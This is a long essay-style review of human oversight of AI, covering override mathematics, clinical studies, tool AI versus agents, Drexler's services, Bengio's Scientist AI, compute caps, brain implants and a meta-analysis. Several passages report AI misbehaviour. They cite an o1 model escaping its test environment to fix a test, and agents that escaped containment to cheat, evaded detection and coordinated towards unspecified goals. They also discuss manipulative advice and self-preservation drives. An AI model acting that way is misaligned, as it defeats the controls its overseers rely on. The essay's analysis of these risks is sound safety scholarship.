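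Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning two partners' well-calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it essentially always follows the same one. A partner is well calibrated if events to which it assigns an 80 per cent chance happen 80 per cent of the time. Averaging the two probabilities can therefore do worse than either partner alone, and so can trusting whoever is more confident. The exception is when a partner is completely certain, as in the broken-leg case. The theorem concerns the worst case, so these rules may still work well in many settings. It also assumes that nobody has a record of how the two partners have done on the same cases, which could show when to trust each one.

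*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models a person who doesn't know how good the AI is. If she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth, she could benefit from any new information in them. If she knows only that the forecasts are somewhat informative, she can guarantee doing better than she would alone as long as the AI's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If they do, she can guarantee this only if the AI is good enough, or her own judgement poor enough, to make up for it.

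Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models were positively correlated, at 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Prompts that told the models to think differently made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. A person might still gain from such an AI, but couldn't be sure in advance.

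### The thresholds for helping and replacing

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happens as an AI improves. In its model, a person and an AI estimate an unknown number, such as a house's sale price, from many independent, noisy clues. Each sees some of the clues and averages them. The aim is to minimize the squared error of the final estimate.

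The *precision* of an estimate measures its quality and equals one divided by the variance of its error, so twice as many clues give twice the precision. The person's estimate has precision *h* and the machine's has precision *m*. Everyone also starts with a rough idea of the answer from general experience, with precision *k*.

The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If a valuer works from three recent sales nearby, and the AI uses two of them and one she hasn't seen, the overlap is two thirds. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field and stays about the same as AI improves, because an AI that draws more clues from the same pool picks up those the person has and those she lacks in fixed proportions. A new source of data, such as a new kind of sensor, could change the overlap.

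A perfectly rational person would work out which part of the AI's estimate was new to her and give weight only to that. She could never do worse with the AI than without it, and removing her could never reduce the error. Real people often treat two sources as independent when both rest on the same evidence, a mistake known as *correlation neglect*. If the valuer simply averages the AI's estimate with her own, the two shared sales count twice as much as the other two. If both shared sales happened to be at unusually high prices, the AI's agreement makes her more confident in an estimate that is too high.

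Amin and colleagues calculate the average squared error of a person who uses AI in this way as

1/*T* + 2λ*m*/*T*², where *T* = *k* + *h* + *m*.

The person alone has an error of 1/(*k* + *h*), and the AI alone 1/(*k* + *m*). If the overlap is below one half, the AI helps her however weak it is. If it is above one half, the AI helps only when its precision exceeds

(*k* + *h*)(2λ − 1).

Below that threshold, counting the shared clues twice does more harm than the new clues do good. But a sufficiently precise AI does better without her. The assisted person has a larger error than the AI alone once *m* exceeds

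[*h* − 2λ*k* + √((*h* − 2λ*k*)² + 8λ*h*(*k* + *h*))] / 4λ.

Complementarity exists only between the threshold for helping and the threshold for replacing. As the overlap rises, the helping threshold rises and the replacing threshold falls, until they meet at an overlap of λ = 1/2 + *h*/(2(*k* + *h*)). At any higher overlap, the person and the AI together are never the best choice.

With *k* and *h* both equal to 1 and an overlap of 0.67, AI starts to help at a precision of 0.68 and should replace the person at about 1.10. The formulas give these average squared errors for three AIs of different quality:

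| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Perfectly rational person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

The weak AI makes the person's estimate slightly worse. She and the AI that matches her do better together than either does alone. The strongest AI also improves her estimate, but she makes its estimate worse, as she does with any AI more than about 10 per cent more precise than she is. At an overlap of 0.45, any AI improves her estimate, and she improves the AI's until its precision reaches about 1.55. Above an overlap of 0.75, it is best for her to work alone until the AI is more precise than she is, and then for the AI to work alone.

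Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This seems too strong, even within their own model, because an AI can't become more precise than its available clues allow, and that limit may lie below the threshold for replacing the person. For example, with *k* and *h* again equal to 1 and an overlap of 0.1, the threshold is about 5.7. If the clues available to the AI limit its precision to 4, the person stays useful permanently, because she has clues the AI will never get. The conclusion therefore holds only where AI can eventually obtain enough of the relevant information.

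In another respect, the model overstates the value of adding a person, because it ignores the cost of their time. With the strongest AI in the table, even a perfectly rational person reduces the error by less than 2 per cent compared with the AI alone, and few employers would pay a salary for such a small improvement.

Nobody has yet measured how much human and AI information overlaps in different professions. The thresholds also depend on correlation neglect being the main mistake, and people misuse AI in other ways. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which people and an AI relied on different information, so they should have worked well together. The AI's predictions carried about 65 per cent of the possible information value, and people's unaided decisions about 15 per cent. With the AI's help, people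 reached only about 30 per cent. Double counting can't easily explain this, because their information overlapped so little.

### Formal conditions for synergy

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, avoid assumptions about how people think. They record only whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right or wrong. Their word for complementarity is *synergy*, and their main theorem uses three conditions:

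1. *Agreement*: when the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer becomes the final decision.
2. *Human correction*: when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than not.
3. *Algorithmic correction*: when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than not.

If agreement holds, synergy occurs exactly when both kinds of correction occur. If the AI is also more accurate than the human, synergy occurs exactly when human correction does. This is the condition from the override example, where 7*g* has to exceed 27*b*. The proof is little more than careful counting, which makes the theorem hard to dispute. A hospital can use the theorem to work out what to record if it wants to know whether its doctors improve on its software.

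Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical studies. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from the paper's counts, show the override ratio the doctors needed and the one they achieved.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Ratio needed | Ratio achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
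| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 2.08 | 1.45 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.72 | 2.74 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.94 | 4.70 |

Synergy occurred in the three studies where the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, and in none of the four where the AI was better. In those four, the AI improved the doctors' results but would have done better alone. The spinal X-ray study did not meet the agreement condition, because doctors sometimes abandoned an answer they and the AI had agreed on. Campagner and colleagues therefore proved a more general theorem, which requires corrections to outweigh any net loss from such reversals.

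They call the pattern in the four failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. But judging by their counts, the doctors in those studies seem to have trusted the AI too little. Doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time, so they gave up few useful corrections. Doctors who were wrong when the AI was right also kept their answer 59 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with only 23 per cent in the successful colorectal study.

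Seven studies are too few to show that people can't improve on a more accurate AI, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. People came close to doing so in the inflammation study. Researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven studies, including all four failures, and doctors might find a real program's mistakes easier or harder to recognise.

### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) raises several objections to judging human-AI teams by complementarity, which requires the team to be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. One is that complementarity can be calculated only once the right answer is known, so it can't help a patient decide whether to believe today's diagnosis. It also compares accuracy only in relative terms, so a doctor and an AI that are both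 very inaccurate can achieve it by being slightly less inaccurate together. And it ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. If a doctor spends an extra six minutes on each of 1,000 cases to gain one percentage point of accuracy, each avoided error takes ten hours of her time.

Ferrario and colleagues defend a narrower role for complementarity, in which a record of it is one kind of evidence that a particular way of combining a person and an AI is reliable. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that people are justified in accepting a result if a reliable process produced it. Other evidence of reliability includes tests on new kinds of cases, staff training and monitoring after software updates. One of their examples is a student who uses a free chatbot for mathematics exercises and checks its steps against textbooks. He often catches its mistakes, and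 it sometimes catches his. A classmate who copies the homework has some reason to trust the answers, though less than if someone had tested the chatbot properly.

Another example is a forensic examiner who uses a program to compare voices on recordings. She and the program usually agree, so combining their judgments adds little accuracy, while every extra check takes time and has to be defensible in court. Her laboratory can be reliable without making complementarity a goal.

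This defence convincingly explains what the score means, but it gives people only a conditional place. Ferrario and colleagues accept that if an AI were perfect at a task, no team could beat it, and a person who deferred to it would still be part of a reliable process. That person would not make the process any more accurate. Past complementarity is also weaker evidence when the software changes every few months, because a doctor who has learned to spot one version's mistakes may miss the next version's.

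### Limits of the models

These models treat each decision separately and hold the person's abilities fixed. A valuer who used the same AI for years might learn when to distrust it, or she might forget how to value a house without it. Amin and colleagues leave repeated use to future work.

The models also need a right answer to score decisions against. An X-ray either shows a fracture or doesn't, and a house eventually sells for some price. Nobody can measure opportunity or risk for a choice with no such answer, such as the choice between care for premature babies and care for the very old.

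Even where there is a right answer, someone has to choose what to aim for. Simple accuracy treats a missed fracture and a false alarm as equally bad, which few patients would accept. In the Bayesian framework, the person and the AI both try to minimise the same squared error, but the mathematics doesn't determine who should choose that aim.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that when an AI is more accurate than a person, the person can improve simply by always following it, which raises the question of why she should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons. One reason to involve her is that the AI may have the wrong aims, and the models can help estimate how much accuracy is lost by guarding against this. If the doctor in the first example overruled the AI, which is 90 per cent accurate, at random in half of their disagreements, the two would get only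 80 X-rays in 100 right. She would lose far less accuracy if she overruled it only in emergencies, provided she could recognise one.

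## Designs that limit the machine or enlarge the person

A person adds little accuracy to a machine that is nearly always right, but someone may still have to stop it if its aims are wrong. Some researchers want to make that easier by building machines that have no aims, or too little power to pursue any. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have suggested changing the person instead, by connecting brains to computers.

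### Tool AI

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts by itself. *Tool AI* only answers or advises, and leaves the action to people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Singularity Institute was a charity that hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent machine goals that suit people. Karnofsky thought that probably nobody could do this. He put the chance of a disastrous result above 90 per cent even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

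Karnofsky's model of a safer system was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, adjust or ignore. He described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can always write the program to show the action instead of carrying it out. Nothing in those instructions rewards misleading the user, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to do it.

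One objection was that a very capable tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could recommend what to collect and let people decide, and that they could skip some of the reviews as it proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but a tool could gradually become an agent this way as people let it do more without review.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He thought Google Maps made the problem look too easy, because a driver can understand a route. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a planning program recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, people may not even be able to verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

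Yudkowsky argued that requiring a program to give explanations people understand brings back the danger, because the program then has to model the user and select explanations by their effect on the user's mind. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient understands the reply and kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

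This objection is strong against a program that chooses its words for the effect they will have. It is weaker against one that reports its calculations in a fixed format, though such reports may be impossible to follow. People can also test some answers they can't understand. A laboratory could make the protein and see whether it kills tumour cells, but nobody can test a foreign policy in a laboratory.

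Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally comes as a tool. A computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate memory, and a car doesn't ask before adjusting its fuel mix, because human advice would be too much trouble to get or add too little. He admitted that he hadn't yet been able to say exactly what people gain by approving a machine's suggestions. Part of the answer, from the override calculations above, is that approval improves accuracy only if the person can tell bad suggestions from good ones.

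### Why tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that tools will lose to agents on both cost and intelligence. The cost argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose a program drafts an insurance decision in one minute and an employee checks it in nine. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the total falls only from ten minutes to just over nine. Removing the employee would originally have made the process ten times faster, but now it would be about 900 times faster. Every improvement in the machine therefore gives competing firms more reason to remove the person.

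Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a researcher wants to find a material's melting point to the nearest degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000. If each test halves the remaining range, ten tests are enough. Testing at random temperatures would take hundreds of tests or more to do as well. Gwern gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which learned to play like a professional by predicting moves in human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. He adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to just answer, so it can match any tool, provided it learns when acting doesn't help.

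The cost argument seems right wherever speed matters and mistakes do little harm. The learning argument is less convincing as a case against tools, because Gwern uses "action" for several different things. AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a simulated game. A program that chooses its own training examples doesn't need the power to spend money, and people could train a system in these ways and then deploy it only to answer questions. His proof also covers performance but not safety, since an agent that could limit itself to answering might not do so.

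Gwern himself points out that the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate agents purely by predicting text. A system can therefore acquire broad abilities from fixed data, as defenders of tools hope. But such a tool is also easy to turn into an agent, since a user can ask the model what an agent would do next and connect the answer to a computer that does it.

A tool might even recommend that its owner let it act. *Tools want to become agents* describes a program that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources. Those resources include the program itself, which may be cleverer than anything else the owner has, so the best plan could be to let the program act. The owner could still refuse, but would have to turn down the plan that looked most likely to work.

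Yudkowsky's side has since shifted its argument from what programmers might choose to what training produces. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven. Its evidence includes an OpenAI model, o1, that escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. That is one incident, and a model that works around a faulty test doesn't necessarily have lasting goals of its own.

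Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI. He was right about the first popular chatbots, which waited for questions and answered them, but companies then turned the same models into agents by giving them browsers, code and long assignments. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, reports that in the preceding months such agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

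### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed getting very broad abilities from *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, rather than from one all-purpose agent. Translation is his clearest example. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task still ends once it has turned one text into another, and neither money nor its own survival would help it do that.

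Drexler's collection of AI services could also keep improving, and speed up AI research, without any single program rewriting itself. One service might design training methods, another might test new systems and a third might monitor them in use. Developers could test a finished product before releasing it and have rival systems look for its faults. Agents would also exist, but as products with limited jobs.

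Drexler also proposed a way to avoid manipulative advice. A system that recommends whatever will lead to the best final result has an incentive to influence the client's choice, because the result depends on it. He suggested that the system instead estimate what would follow if the client took each option, and be scored only on those estimates. A doctor's program could then report that surgery offers a 70 per cent chance of recovery and drugs 60 per cent, and its score would not improve if the patient chose surgery. Drexler conceded that the market might still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

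Drexler expected people to give machines authority over tactical decisions that reward quick reactions, such as those in missile defence and high-speed trading, but to keep authority over strategy. Strategy usually allows time to think. American nuclear planners, for instance, spend years on a strategy that provides for a response within minutes. A machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders would gain little by giving up the choice.

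This is a good answer to the claim that competition must eventually remove people from every decision, but it is less reassuring about how much their decisions would count. Drexler suggested that a leader short of time could scan a menu of excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". But a system that has cut 1,000 possible policies to four has already done most of the choosing, and a leader who picks among the four by instinct adds little. People would also need to set the criteria for the menu.

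The design gives up the convenience of assigning a very broad job to one system and letting it work out the rest. Drexler argued that it loses no ability, because a coordinating service could present all the others through a single interface. But such a coordinator, given an open-ended goal and permission to call on the other services, would look a lot like an agent. He acknowledged that there is no clear line between services and agents, that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour by accident, and that people could order an agent from the services that build AI. He thought someone would probably build a general autonomous agent unless others prevented it.

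Developers have so far trained large general models and then given them particular jobs, whereas Drexler emphasised assembling broad ability mainly from specialised parts. His distinction between a broad model and a bounded task still applies, because a company can limit what each copy of a model may do and for how long.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio's alternative, the *Scientist AI*, would not be trained to have goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) blame two common training methods for dangerous goals. Models that imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and models that learn from rewards may find harmful ways to get more reward. The Scientist AI would instead have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a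 probability. Bengio and his colleagues want it to help human scientists, check actions that AI agents propose, and assist research on building smarter AI safely.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the details. The system works in three stages:

1. *Preparing the data.* Software marks each statement as either an observed fact or something that a particular person said. "The bridge is closed" would normally become "a user of this forum wrote that the bridge is closed".
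2. *Prediction.* A neural network, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true given everything in the data. It can answer at once, or average over explanations that a second network, the Explainer, proposes in ordinary language.
3. *Release.* Conventional code decides whether to give out the answer, after using the Predictor to estimate the harm that releasing it might cause.

The first stage matters because it turns what people say into evidence. Suppose the bridge is closed on 10 per cent of days. On a day when it is closed, there is a 60 per cent chance that someone on the forum says so, and on other days there is a 10 per cent chance of a false report. After a report, the probability that the bridge is closed is

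(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40 per cent.

A model that imitates the forum learns how often people write such a sentence, whereas the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. It would likewise treat a person's written plea for life as a fact about that person, and so be less likely to copy the wish to survive.

The training also has to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that nobody may reward or select a version of the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. If developers kept whichever version had best predicted bank failures in the real world, they might end up with one whose warnings came true because they caused panics. Training on a fixed set of past data does not reward such self-fulfilling warnings. Later events may enter the data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations.

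Some predictions can still fulfil themselves. If customers trust the system, a bank could fail because the system predicted failure, or survive because it predicted survival. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to the code around the Predictor, and that code must follow explicit rules that people can audit. That is a better place for the choice than inside a neural network, but someone still has to write the rules, and they could determine whether the bank survives.

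The release stage compares the odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. It withholds the answer when the logarithm of the ratio exceeds a threshold, α. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 1 in 1,000 with it. The odds increase about tenfold and the natural logarithm is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2.25 would block the answer. The same threshold would allow an answer that raised the chance of harm from 50 to 90 per cent, because the odds then increase only ninefold. Designers could add an absolute limit to block such answers. Either way, the Predictor can't determine how much risk is acceptable, so people would still decide that.

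The main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among possible ones with about the same training score, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If at most one in a billion were dangerous and training made them at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be no more than one in a million. Bengio and his co-authors expect *R* to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in the training rewards that pattern.

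The inequality holds, but nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system. The argument for a small *R* is plausible, since random errors rarely add up to a successful plot. The assumption about *C* is riskier, because trained networks are extremely unusual among all possible networks, and a general ability to plan might help with prediction even if nobody rewards planning. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or harm from interacting Predictors.

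The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no trained system. It lists what the data-preparation stage must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build the system. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million more from Canada and Germany.

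A Scientist AI would sometimes decline to answer, and it would give up learning from the results of its own actions, which Gwern regards as the best way to learn. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could easily turn it into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, following its answer, reporting what happened and asking again. A programmer could automate that loop in an afternoon. The Predictor's honesty would not make the goal any better, so security measures and laws would have to prevent people from using it this way.

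The Scientist AI could be used to check other AIs, so adopting it wouldn't require a world without agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and separate verification and operational controls would guard against the Predictor's errors. People would decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, and could shut the whole arrangement down, but they wouldn't approve each patch.

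### Aguirre's limit on computing power

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes rules against systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre, a co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, doesn't rely on developers to choose safe designs. A system with all three properties could replace people across most work and would be much harder to control. He accepts systems that lack at least one of the properties and wants companies to build better ones. A program that predicts protein shapes is intelligent but narrow and passive. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A chatbot without access to other software can discuss almost anything but responds only when prompted.

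Since autonomy and generality are hard to measure, he would enforce the limit mainly through computing power. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are difficult to hide. He proposes a cap of 10²⁷ calculations for training a model and 10²⁰ calculations a second for running one. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so 100,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach the training cap. Companies would have to account for their computing power, and chips could need regular cryptographic permission to keep working. Below the caps, regulation would become stricter as a system gained more of the three properties. Developers of systems that combined all three would be liable for any harm, even without proof of negligence.

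This plan can work without anyone understanding what goes on inside a model, which is an advantage, but computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after ten years a model at the cap could do what would once have taken about 1,000 times as much. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and enforcement would become harder as smaller data centres became able to train powerful models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used about half of the training cap in 2025, so the largest models of late 2026 have probably passed it. If so, adopting the cap now would require companies to give up existing systems, whereas earlier it would only have stopped future ones.

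The plan gives up the benefits of the largest systems, including those that aren't agents. It could block a Scientist AI, which Bengio and his co-authors expect to become safer as it gets more computing power. A cap also can't stop a user from wrapping a general, intelligent chatbot in a loop that lets it act, so below the cap safety depends entirely on liability and inspection. Countries could agree to raise the cap later, perhaps after someone had shown that a larger system was safe, so the plan is closer to a long pause than to a permanent ban. Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" also aims to keep very capable systems within limits, but as one company's policy and not a law.

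### Merging with machines

Musk and Altman have both argued that people should join with AI because they can't otherwise keep up with it. Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks the main problem is that people type with their fingers or thumbs, while computers exchange information at enormous speed. He thinks a direct link to the brain would let people work closely enough with AI to avoid being left behind.

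In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected conflict between two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, and called a merger probably the best case. He used "merger" loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, published the main evidence against Musk's version in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* in December 2024. They estimated how much information people express through their actions, counting one *bit* for each choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

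Other skills give similar results. Specifying the order of a shuffled pack of cards takes about 226 bits, since there are 52! possible orders. A memory champion who learned the order in just under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The senses gather something like a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of it. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about the same 10 bits a second, and said he could use a telephone instead.

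Trials of brain implants haven't yet tested that prediction, because all the participants have paralysis and the implants are still slower than healthy speech. In most of these trials, electrodes record activity in brain areas that control speech, and software turns it into words as the person tries to talk. Justin Jude and colleagues instead decoded attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. The last column below uses Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per letter, with five letters to a word, and ignores errors.

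| Trial | People | Words a minute | Wrong words | Bits a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 24% | 5.2 |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 78 | 25% | 6.5 |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | 32 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Card and colleagues, 2025 (same man, at home) | 1 | 56 | about 1% | 4.7 |
| Jude and colleagues, 2026 (typing, faster of two people) | 2 | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |

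Metzger's system chose from 1,024 words, while Willett's and Card's used a vocabulary of 125,000. Neuralink, which had 21 trial participants by January 2026, has concentrated on moving a cursor. It reported that its first participant reached 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. These are wonderful results for people who had lost the ability to speak or use a computer, and they clearly count as augmentation. But the systems restore part of an ordinary ability, and none of the trials showed anyone reasoning faster.

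A faster connection would help judgement only if the connection were what slowed it down. Suppose an official reads a 2,000-word recommendation from an AI in 8 minutes, thinks about it for 20, and types a 60-word reply in half a minute. An implant that transmitted the reply instantly would save less than 2 per cent of her time. If it could also put the recommendation into her head instantly, the total would fall by only 30 per cent, because she would still need 20 minutes to think, and in that time the AI might produce another thousand recommendations.

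Exercising the final say doesn't take many bits; the hard part is knowing which option to choose. At 10 bits a second, a person could choose one of 1,024 options every second, and a veto needs only one bit.

Defenders of merger can reply that 10 bits a second measures deliberate behaviour and misses much of what the brain does. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski have objected that controlling a moving body takes far more information than Zheng and Meister count. This is a fair criticism if the number is meant to describe the whole brain, but judging a policy is more like typing or playing chess than keeping one's balance. Defenders can also reply that people lose time turning half-formed ideas into words. An implant that could transmit a mental image, or search a library as easily as a person recalls a name, might shorten the thinking as well. Licklider found that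 most of his own "thinking" time went on clerical preparation, so the gain could be large, but much of it would come from better software on an ordinary screen, without surgery.

The most ambitious reply is that a true merger would give a person new machinery for thinking, not just a better connection to a computer. The official could then judge 1,000 recommendations because part of her mind would run on a computer. If that part did the judging, however, it would need the same checks as any other AI, since calling it part of her wouldn't show that it shared her aims. The merger might also make her a worse check on other machines, because if her AI was similar to them, she would probably share more of their information and errors.

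A closer connection also makes it harder to keep a thought from being treated as an instruction. In a study published in 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded words that four people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. The system could sometimes pick up inner speech that the participants hadn't meant to share, so the researchers tested a lock that kept the decoder off until the person imagined a password. The system recognised the password more than 98 per cent of the time.

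## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Tool AI, Drexler's services and the Scientist AI all leave people to judge the AI's output. Researchers can measure how well people do this by giving the same task to people alone, to an AI alone and to the two together. When the AI outperforms people at a task, people usually do better with its help than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

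### The 2024 meta-analysis

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because many experiments tested several conditions, they had 370 results to compare.

Some experiments measured accuracy, and others measured error or quality. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

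| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were the better partner | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was the better partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
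| The same, for tasks of creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But on average, the better of the two working alone did better than the two together. Adding an AI to a stronger person improved performance by about half a standard deviation, while adding a person to a stronger AI reduced it by about as much.

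One set of experiments in the sample shows both effects. It used the same screen layout, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

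Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it may not be the whole explanation. The override calculations also imply that someone more accurate than the AI doesn't need to be as careful about when to overrule it.

The difference between deciding and creating is less certain. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks such as writing text or making images. Their average gain could be due to chance, although the gap between the two kinds of task is probably real. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work is easier to divide. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the details, whereas in most of the decision experiments both partners made the whole decision and the person then chose between their answers. The three experiments that assigned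 each partner separate parts of a task in advance showed an average gain of 0.22, but they produced only four results.

Many researchers had tried to help people by showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Neither made a significant difference.

Results varied widely between experiments. About 98 per cent of the variation came from something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital or office. The average of 0.64 is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner. They also had to leave out tasks that either a person or an AI can't do alone, and a partnership might matter most for those tasks.

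Few of the AI systems were generative ones like ChatGPT, and there was some reason to expect newer systems to work better with people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss against the better partner disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. The improvement hasn't lasted. The same team later published *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), a meta-analysis that updates automatically as new experiments appear. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner, by 0.35. The confidence interval for the loss, 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps the earlier one, so this isn't good evidence that the loss has grown.

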